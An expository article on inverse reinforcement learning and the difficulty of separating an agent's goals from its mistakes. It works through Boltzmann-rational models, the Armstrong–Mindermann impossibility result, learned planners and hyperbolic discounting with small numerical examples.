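# Inferring the goals of agents that plan, remember and reason imperfectly

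## How goals are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much it is worth, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the observer has the behaviour and must infer the reward function. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats this definition. Economists study a closely related problem under the name revealed preference.

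Biologists have used IRL to understand animals, and engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. Training a language model can be such a task. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision problem with no reward function, so developers have to build one from human data.

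For some of these purposes, the true reward function hardly matters. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it observes, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is enough for an engineer who wants to copy a good driver, but not for someone who wants to know the driver's goals and predict what the driver would do on a new road.

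### A walker at a junction

Suppose a person stands at the same junction every afternoon. One step left leads to a bakery. One step right leads to a street, and one more step leads to a library. The places are *states*, and turning left or right is an *action*. A transition rule determines which state follows each action. Together with a reward function and a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards, these form a Markov decision process. It is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

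Suppose the walker receives a reward of 8 for arriving at the bakery, 10 for arriving at the library and 0 for entering the street. The walk ends at the bakery or the library, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the walker uses to pick an action in each state. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from there. Turning left has value 8. Turning right has value 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the optimal policy turns right. An asterisk, as in Q*, marks action values when the agent acts optimally from the next step on.

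The observer sees only the walker's turns and has to infer the rewards of 8 and 10 from them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and characterised every reward function that would make it so. A great many qualify, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions that make the observed policy better than its alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, which can be found efficiently with a linear programme. However, the walker's actual rewards are not guaranteed to have this property.

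### The Bayesian version

Real walkers are less regular. Say this one turns right on 73 afternoons out of 100. An optimal agent would never do that unless the two options were exactly tied. Ramachandran and Amir dropped the assumption of infallibility and made better actions merely more probable:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s,a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′ available in s.

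An agent that chooses this way is *Boltzmann-rational*, named after the distribution of the same form in physics. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. When β is zero, the agent picks at random, and as β grows, its choices approach optimality. Because of the division, only differences between action values affect the probabilities.

Bayes' rule then turns choices into a verdict on reward functions. It multiplies the probability that the observer gave a hypothesis beforehand (the prior) by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For reward functions this gives

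P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π [ exp(βQ\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s,a′)) ], with the product running over every observed choice.

Suppose an observer is comparing two candidates. Under the first, the bakery is worth 8 and the library 10, so turning right is better by 1. Under the second, both are worth 10, so turning left is better by 1. With β = 1, each right turn is e (about 2.7) times as probable under the first candidate as under the second, and each left turn is e times as probable under the second as under the first. Seven right turns and three left turns are therefore e⁴, or about 55, times as probable under the first candidate. An observer who began at even odds now gives it a probability of 98%. If the observer had assumed β = 0.1, the same ten turns would have given a factor of only 1.5 and a probability of 60%. So β describes the agent and also determines how much weight the observer gives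 each choice.

The product in the formula depends on Ramachandran and Amir's explicit assumption that the policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change over time or with what the agent has seen or done. They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated agent. One was a learner stopped shortly before it converged on the optimal policy, and the other was a planner that looked ahead slightly fewer steps than the task required. Their estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. Both agents were only mildly imperfect, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method works for agents that make serious mistakes.

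The exponential form is related to a probabilistic model that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed for noisy records of real driving in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a later variant, maximum causal entropy, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its behaviour random, so it tends to favour plans in which mistakes do less harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route on which missing a connection would have serious consequences. They report that most current IRL algorithms assume the agent is fully optimal, Boltzmann-rational or of this maximum causal entropy type.

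### What the choices leave open

The walker in the earlier example turns right 73% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so β times the difference in value is about 1. The choices determine only this product. They fit β = 1 with rewards of 8 for the bakery and 10 for the library, but they fit β = 2 with rewards of 4 and 5 equally well. Doubling β and halving the rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged, so watching the walker on more afternoons can't show which explanation is right.

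*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in two-player competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks just like an erratic one with a lot at stake. The paper assumes a value for the overall size of the rewards. The data then determine β, provided that the players do not choose uniformly at random and that their play carries enough information to determine the relative rewards. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimates are off by the same factor, but the relative weights are unaffected. In simulated games with 20 actions per player, the error in the relative weights stayed low even when the assumed size was wrong by a factor of ten.

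For one agent with a constant β this is harmless, because rescaling a reward function does not change the order of the agent's preferences. It causes errors when β changes and the observer doesn't notice. Suppose the walker is tired on Fridays and turns right only 55% of the time. An observer who holds β fixed will conclude that the library's advantage shrinks on Fridays to a fifth of its usual size. The same problem affects comparisons of how much two people care about something.

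A different ambiguity remains even when β is known. Suppose that entering the street is worth 4.5 to the walker and arriving at the library only 5. Turning right is then worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. This walker enjoys the street for its own sake, but their behaviour at the junction is the same. The general method for changing rewards in this way is *potential shaping*, which assigns any number Φ to each state and adds to the reward for every move the discounted Φ of the state entered minus the Φ of the state left. Along any route the additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting point that is the same for every action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a Boltzmann-rational policy with known β determines the reward function up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible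 results of an action while keeping its average the same.

This ambiguity can matter when the observer applies the inferred reward function to a new environment. As long as the map stays the same, both reward functions lead to the same turns. But suppose the town opens a library entrance right at the junction. If arriving at the library is worth 10, the walker will use the entrance; if it is worth 5, the walker will go to the bakery for 8. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for the standard models of the agent, the ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the observer learned the reward function, but is not guaranteed to be harmless in a new one. For agents with a bonus for randomness, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching agents with the same reward function act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different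 environments.

### What the agent believes

So far the walker has known everything relevant, but agents usually do not. Their situation is then *partially observable*. For example, the library may be shut, and the walker can see from the junction only whether its windows are lit. An agent with incomplete information acts on a *belief state*, the probabilities it assigns to the situations it might be in. It values an action by averaging the action's value over those situations, weighted by their probabilities.

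Bayes' rule is the benchmark for how a belief state should change. The agent multiplies its old probability for each situation by the probability of its new observation in that situation, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the world may have changed in the meantime, the agent first uses the transition rule to carry the old probabilities forward. Suppose the walker starts with a 50% probability that the library is open, and the windows are lit on 90% of open days and 30% of closed ones. Seeing lit windows raises the probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If a shut library is worth nothing, turning right is now worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 = 6.75, which is less than the bakery's value of 8.

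But the walker sees the lit windows and turns right. The library may be worth more than 10 to this person; a value of 12 would be enough. Or the value may be 10, and the walker has read too much into the lights and is 95% sure that the library is open. A single turn can't show whether the walker's goals or beliefs explain the choice. Standard IRL leaves out the explanation based on mistaken beliefs because, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) explains, these methods assume that behaviour is optimal for the task as it really works, apart from some noise in the decision.

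### Where the picture can fail

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a *planner* as a function that maps a reward function to a policy, and that includes all of the agent's reasoning and mistakes. Perfect optimisation is one planner, and Boltzmann-rational choice with a given β is another. The observer sees only the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone does not determine which planner and reward function produced it.

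Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, state that the assumption that people are rational is false, and that psychologists have documented how people violate it since the 1970s. At the junction, the failures could take several forms. A walker who looks only one step ahead compares 8 with 0 and always goes to the bakery, however good the library is. A walker who is wrong about the opening hours sets off for a place that is closed. Another read the opening hours last week but has forgotten them, and *More Than Irrational* (2025) presents a model in which imperfect memory of this sort produces behaviour that looks irrational. A newcomer to the town tries both places for a month before settling on one, which breaks the assumption of a stationary policy.

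The formula for a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices uses the exact optimal values of its actions, so the agent has in effect solved the whole problem correctly and errs only when choosing an action. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that the model does not capture the limits on human reasoning, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to estimate its action values perfectly.

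The slips are also independent from one occasion to the next, and become rarer the more the agent loses by them. Such mistakes average out as data accumulate, but mistakes with a cause recur. Suppose the library is shut on Mondays, the walker doesn't know this, and every Monday the walker turns right towards it. An observer who assumes the walker is informed but noisy compares two hypotheses: a trip to the locked library is worth 1 less than the bakery, or it is worth 1 more. With β = 1, ten Mondays favour the second by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. The observer is now nearly certain that the walker prefers a trip to a locked library over the bakery, and each further Monday adds to that certainty.

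The noise model still has some merit. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) first estimated β from people's feedback on tasks whose reward function was already known, then used that estimate to infer unknown rewards. This worked better than a default of β = 1, even when the errors were systematic. The Monday walker suggests why. With β = 0.1, the factor after ten Mondays is only 2.7, so the observer remains suitably uncertain. But the factor still favours the wrong conclusion, and after a hundred Mondays it is 22,000 again.

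*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. It proposes lowering β for comparisons that a cognitive bias is likely to have distorted. This gives suspect evidence less weight but does not correct for the direction of the bias. To correct for the direction, the observer needs a model of the particular mistake. If the observer assumes the walker believes the library is open, the same ten Mondays become good evidence that the walker likes libraries, but the observer cannot establish that belief from the turns alone.

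## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Suppose a walker makes ten Monday trips to a locked library. The walker may like libraries and have the opening hours wrong, or may like locked doors. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity remains even when the observer knows exactly how the environment works and knows the agent's entire policy. More observation would not help, because such an observer can already predict every action.

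The observer still has to split the policy π into two parts, a planner p and a reward function R. The agent is then a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. A pair is *compatible* with a policy if it produces that policy. The observer knows π and wants to find R, but far too many pairs are compatible with π to identify R from it.

### Explaining a slice of cake

Suppose Nadia eats cake whenever she is alone at home with one, and declines it whenever a colleague offers her some at the office. That is her whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs, so called because they fit any policy at all and explain nothing about it. Applied to Nadia, they look like this:

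| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for eating at home and for declining at the office, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for eating at home and for declining at the office, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she least wants |
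| Indifferent: produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts by reflex |

Most people would prefer a different explanation, perhaps that Nadia wants to eat less sugar but her self-control fails when nobody is looking. That fits her behaviour too, but so does the explanation that she loves cake and is embarrassed to eat in company, which gives her a different goal and no weakness of will.

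Every reward function is compatible with Nadia's behaviour, given a suitable planner. To prove this, we can pair any reward function, such as one that rewards only stamp collecting, with the indifferent planner, which returns Nadia's policy whatever the reward function. Her behaviour also does little to narrow down the planner, because any planner that could produce her policy from some reward function remains a candidate.

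The same gap appears in the Bayesian version of IRL. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), with the sum running over all planners p.

An observer needs a prior over planners, P(p), before they can use behaviour as evidence for or against a reward function, and the behaviour doesn't supply that prior. Ramachandran and Amir in effect put all of the prior on one planner, the Boltzmann-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann see the need for this prior as an example of David Hume's point that no description of what is the case settles what ought to be without a further premise.

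### Why more environments do not help

If the observer knows the planner, watching the agent in sufficiently different environments can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping. It helps much less when the planner is unknown. Taking Nadia to a wedding adds one more line to her policy, and the observer can add a matching line to each degenerate pair. The observer could exclude some explanations by requiring a single planner and a single reward function for all environments. For instance, a reward for turning right at a junction can't explain why the walker turns left after the library moves across the road. But an agent that minimises −R behaves exactly like an agent that maximises R in every possible environment, so the observer can't tell them apart by watching more environments.

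Economists who estimate preferences from choices face a version of the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that one cannot recover the discount factor, rewards and beliefs from behaviour without further restrictions. Analysts usually fix one unknown in order to learn another. If they assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, choices become informative about rewards. Sometimes it is safer to assume the rewards instead. For example, a player who is serving presumably gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Given that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the player's choices reveal what they believe.

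### What a wrong guess can cost

An observer who can't identify the reward function may also be unable to find a policy that is tolerable under all the candidates. The *regret* of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. By this theorem, any policy the observer adopts has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function.

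A small example shows where the half comes from. A household robot decides whether to buy cake for Nadia. If she wants it, buying is worth 1 and not buying is worth −1. If she doesn't, the values are reversed. Always buying risks a regret of 2, the maximum, and so does never buying. Tossing a coin has an expected value of 0 in both cases, so its regret is 1, half the maximum. The robot can't guarantee a lower regret, because for any R it considers possible, −R is possible too, and its regrets under the two always add up to the difference in value between the best policy and the worst. That difference is 2 here, so at least one of the regrets must be 1 or more.

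NIPS accepted the paper in 2018 and published a referee's comments on it. The referee pointed out that this part was hardly new after the work of Everitt and colleagues, and advised emphasising the argument about simplicity. That was good advice, because an impossibility result is unsurprising when nothing is assumed about the planner. Scientists also face endlessly many theories that fit their data, and they choose among them by preferring simple ones.

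### Why the simplest explanation is no better

To make "simple" precise, Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Write K(x) for the complexity of x. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes only a short extra instruction. The policy is therefore never much more complex than any pair that produces it:

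K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a, where a is the length of that instruction.

In the other direction, anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair from it with another short program. For the indifferent planner, written p_π here, the program is "ignore the reward function and return π":

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + b.

Combining the two gives K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b for every compatible pair. So no explanation of Nadia's behaviour can be more than a + b shorter than the one in which she wants nothing. The greedy pair is just as simple, because its reward function only checks whether an action is the one the policy would choose. Negating both parts of any pair adds little more than two minus signs to its description, so a sensible reward function and its exact opposite have nearly the same complexity.

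All of this depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct account of Nadia and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the operations above be short to write, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an old open problem. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of 20 bits is a factor of about a million. A difference of that size could easily decide between a sensible pair and a degenerate one, but the choice of language could reverse it.

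The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer. Their main argument is that a sensible account of a person has to specify how far they fall short of their own goals in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this information, because two of them imply that the person never errs and the anti-greedy one implies that the person errs as badly as possible at every step. People also disagree about what counts as an error, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so a particular verdict seems to add information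 that wasn't in the policy.

This argument is suggestive but not conclusive. The sensible pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy, because the policy is also very complex. If human brains contain something like goals and something like a planner, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might well include both. The referee also objected that the draft had not justified its complexity assumption, but found the reply persuasive. If the argument worked in general, it might also seem to prove too much. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that lists everything that happens, yet nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

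But physicists mostly need their theories to predict. The pairs that fit Nadia all make the same predictions, but a helper would act differently depending on which one it used. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes this distinction explicitly: the philosopher Daniel Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to things in order to predict them better, whereas an observer might instead attribute them in order to satisfy a person's preferences, and predicting well doesn't guarantee success at that. The sign reversal is also a problem whether or not the conjecture is true, because even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be only a few bits more complex.

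Other measures of simplicity fail in similar ways. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward function favours the empty reward, and requiring a simple planner allows the greedy one. Even requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex fails, because a degenerate pair can use the greedy explanation in some states and the indifferent one in the rest. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* is Armstrong's informal version of the argument. In an introduction to it, the researcher Rohin Shah noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every method of favouring simple models in machine learning, but he still took it as a sign that those methods would fall short.

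### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and lapses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not get from watching behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Examples include "People do better than chance at getting what they want", "This person wants to win the game", and the Boltzmann-rational model itself.

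*Reward learning summary*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to state such an assumption in general terms. It scores each planner by the average reward it would earn on randomly chosen reward functions, and treats high-scoring planners as more probable, on the grounds that evolution would have favoured them. This makes the anti-greedy planner improbable, because it does badly at nearly everything. However, a perfect planner scores highest, and it can explain Nadia's behaviour only if she wants every slice she eats. The prior would need a second assumption, about reward functions, to allow for ordinary mistakes.

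Knowing how the agent works inside doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong describes a machine whose complete algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. This algorithm is compatible with three interpretations. The machine may value pressing the first button, and the switch coerces it into pressing the second. It may value pressing the second, and the switch frees it to do so. Or the switch may change what it values.

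The code can be more informative when its parts have meanings. In an appendix to the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, and could then tell which goal she had. This works only if the quantity labelled "probability of winning" in her procedure represents her probability of winning. That is a modest assumption for a program with helpful variable names,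 but identifying such a quantity in a human brain is a separate research problem.

One commenter under Armstrong's post suggested two constraints, that the planner should be much better than random at achieving the reward and that it should be quick to compute. Armstrong agreed that such constraints exclude many absurd candidates, but thought that isolating the right one would take so many constraints that the designer would in effect be specifying the answer by hand. Another reply gave a reason to distrust even constraints that look harmless. If human activity is making the future worse than random action would, an AI system built on the first constraint would have to conclude that people want the worse future. The constraints would reduce the set of candidates, but nobody in the exchange showed how much regret would remain.

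### Why a better predictor is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made a similar argument without the mathematics in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to infer from this table any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and he considered it far from solved.

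Christiano argues that a system that only has to match a human expert can copy the expert, and that it will do this better with a more accurate model of the expert. But even a perfectly accurate model only allows imitation. To do better than the expert, the system has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so that it can leave them out. Christiano therefore considers the model of error "the main affair" rather than a correction to add at the end. Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but more accurate predictions do not show where to draw the line between goal and mistake.

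He does not expect biology to draw the line between goals and mistakes either. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same objection to treating biases as efficient shortcuts for the environments humans evolved in.

Christiano thinks that in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, people behave rationally enough that a simple model of their errors is close enough to the truth. He doubts this holds for designing a city or running a company. One conference referee was less concerned, and wrote in comments that NIPS published that existing methods perform well enough even though they aren't guaranteed to find the true reward function. The two views are compatible, because the referee had in mind the usual purpose of IRL,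 which is to reproduce the behaviour of an agent that is already good at its task.

### Learning the planner from data

The obvious response is to learn the planner too, instead of assuming one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated agents whose true rewards they knew. They accepted the impossibility result and looked for the weakest assumptions that would avoid it.

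Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This lets the observer combine evidence from many tasks, but it doesn't rule out an agent that minimises −R instead of maximising the reward R. To rule that out, they added one of two assumptions. In one version, the observer knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks, and can learn how it plans from those before inferring its rewards in the others. In the other, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the agent is close to optimal.

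The planner was a *value iteration network*, a neural network with an approximate planning calculation built into it. Because the calculation is differentiable, one can adjust the network to reproduce an agent's behaviour given the rewards, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards instead. When no rewards were known, the researchers first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the biased agents' behaviour. Starting from a planner trained on optimal agents introduced the assumption that the biased agents were near-optimal.

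The tasks were random 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried positive or negative rewards. Six kinds of agent moved around them. One was optimal, and a myopic one saw only nearby rewards. Two discounted the future inconsistently, but only one of these anticipated its own future temptations. Of the remaining two, one overestimated the chance that a move would go as planned, and the other underestimated it. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve agents in total. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the method with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also tested how well each inferred planner and reward function predicted the agent's actions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

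| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to assume a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
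| Planner and rewards learned together, no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner, assuming an optimal agent | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. The paper's conclusion is gloomier, that replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. This conclusion is based on the optimal agent, for which the exact planner earned 98.1% and the method without known rewards earned 88.5%. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for that method, but its table shows that this figure belongs to a variant that trains the planner and rewards in turn.) The exact planner also did well on biased agents as long as they were not noisy. But it earned only 8.7% when the agent was Boltzmann-rational, against 91.4% for the planner learned from known rewards, and over all twelve agents it did much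 worse than both learning methods. So approximate planning does reduce performance, but whether that loss outweighs the gain from learning the biases depends on how noisy the agents are.

In the fifth row of the table, which matters most for the theory, the joint method without the optimal starting point predicted actions on new grids better than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were nearly worthless. The exact planner made the worst predictions and, for this agent, inferred the best rewards. A researcher who chose between these methods by testing their predictions in unfamiliar environments would therefore have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. Christiano's argument would lead one to expect this result, although prediction accuracy is a rough measure here because several actions are often equally good.

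It is less clear how the successful versions would transfer to people, and Shah and colleagues tested no human subjects. Seven out of eight tasks came with their true rewards. For people, someone would have to judge what the true rewards are, which is again a normative assumption. Shah and colleagues also call it a strong assumption that the planner stays the same across tasks, since people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

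Later work has mostly changed which assumption is used to separate goals from mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses examples with known rewards, and concludes that methods using behaviour alone must depend on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes that the agent improves with practice, which would rule out an agent that reliably seeks what it dislikes.

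If the observer knows the planner, a bias need not be an obstacle to inferring the agent's goals. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which going after either of two rewards means risking a fall into a hole. A rational agent avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer the agent's preference from that choice.

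## Agents that plan too little or discount inconsistently

An observer can allow for bad planning by modelling it, as it can for over-optimism. But there are many ways to plan badly, and each needs its own model.

### Preferences that reverse

The walker at the junction multiplied rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay, which is called *exponential discounting*. As two future rewards come a step closer, their values grow by the same factor, so the agent's preference between them never changes.

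Under *hyperbolic discounting*, the agent instead divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k = 1 and Alice can choose between a donut worth 10 now and a meal at a vegetarian café worth 18 one step later, she values the donut at 10 and the meal at 18/2 = 9, so she takes the donut. Three steps earlier, she valued the donut at 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal at 18/5 = 3.6, so she preferred the meal. Her preference changes because one more step of delay halves the value of a reward available now, but reduces the value of a reward three steps away by only a fifth.

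People show reversals of this kind in experiments. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a range of behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting fits human behaviour better than exponential discounting does. It also cites a proof from 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces a reversal.

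The discount function alone does not determine what Alice will do, because her plan depends on what she expects herself to choose later. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model two types of agent that differ in this expectation. Both calculate the expected utility of an action a in state s at delay d as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

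where U is the undiscounted utility and the average runs over the next state s′ and the next action a′. Both then choose as a Boltzmann-rational agent would, using the values at d = 0. A *naive* agent predicts a′ with the delay set to d + 1, so it expects its future self to weigh the options as it weighs them now. A *sophisticated* agent predicts a′ with the delay set to 0, which is how it really will choose when the time comes.

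Evans and colleagues put a naive and a sophisticated agent in a small grid of streets and restaurants. Alice, the naive agent, takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, which leads past a donut shop, and she goes into the shop when she reaches it. Beth, the sophisticated agent, has similar tastes but foresees that she would give in on the short route, so she takes a longer route around the shop.

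With the numbers above, Beth does better by taking the detour. On the short route she would end up at the donut shop, which is worth 2.5 from where she starts. A detour that reaches the café in five steps instead of four is worth 18/6 = 3. Without a detour, she might as well go straight to the nearest donut shop, unless she valued the café enough to be sure of walking past the donuts.

### Inferring preferences from a detour

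To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues treat almost everything about the agent as unknown: its utilities, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its impatience k, the noise in its choices, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or consistent. Every value within fixed limits starts out equally probable. The program calculates the probability of the observed walk under each combination of values on a grid, then applies Bayes' rule.

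Even one walk can put bounds on how much Alice values the café. Suppose the observer knows that a donut is worth 10 to her, that k = 1, and that she set out for the café. Then the café's value v must satisfy v/5 > 10/4, because she preferred the café at the start, and v/2 < 10, because she gave in at the donut shop. So v lies between 12.5 and 20, and the observer can conclude that Alice values the café more, even though she ate a donut. In the grid, the observer can tell that she set out for the café because she did not go to a second branch of the donut shop, closer to her starting point, as she would have if she had wanted donuts all along. The program similarly inferred that either Alice's choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café more than donuts, though not much more.

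Beth may also have made the detour because she wanted noodles, then found the noodle shop closed and settled for the café. Evans and colleagues allowed for this by adding a closed noodle shop to the longer route, without assuming that the agent knew it was closed. The program can't determine from one walk which explanation is right, but it infers how they depend on each other. If Beth was confident that the shop was open, her route is most probable when she likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, the route gives no information about how much she likes them.

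Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human onlookers. In one experiment, 120 people judged Alice's walk or Beth's after seeing two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In another, 71 people saw a single walk without this background and wrote their own explanations. The program's three most likely kinds of explanation matched the people's, and both rankings put time inconsistency below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. Temptation explains the walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, like the one from 12.5 to 20, which makes it a less likely explanation.

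In the last experiment, 50 people saw an agent visit the donut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency concluded that the agent preferred donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise. Of the 50 people, 27 (54%) thought the agent preferred the café. Such a narrow majority is weak evidence that people generally reason as the program does, although many of them clearly did more than count visits.

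These experiments test whether the program agrees with onlookers, who could also be wrong. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work. They also treat Alice's undiscounted utilities as what she really wants, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Someone could instead argue that Alice simply wants donuts whenever they are close.

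Even a perfectly patient agent can behave like Alice. Suppose it has to estimate how good each future reward will be, and the variance of its errors grows in proportion to the delay d. It should then move more distant estimates further towards the average reward it expects. If that average is zero and the rewards and errors are normally distributed, then by Bayes' rule it should divide each estimate by 1 + kd, where k is the error variance added per step of delay divided by the variance of the rewards. On average it chooses as a hyperbolic discounter would, but because of poor foresight rather than temptation. A helper could help Beth by blocking the way to the donut shop, but this agent would benefit more from a better description of the café.

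### Short horizons

A simpler model of limited planning has the agent ignore everything after a certain point. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) explains that earlier models of short-sighted agents, including the one in *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (Evans and Goodman, 2015), give zero reward to states beyond a time horizon. The walker who looks one step ahead and always goes to the bakery is such an agent. An observer who doesn't know about the horizon will conclude that the walker dislikes the library.

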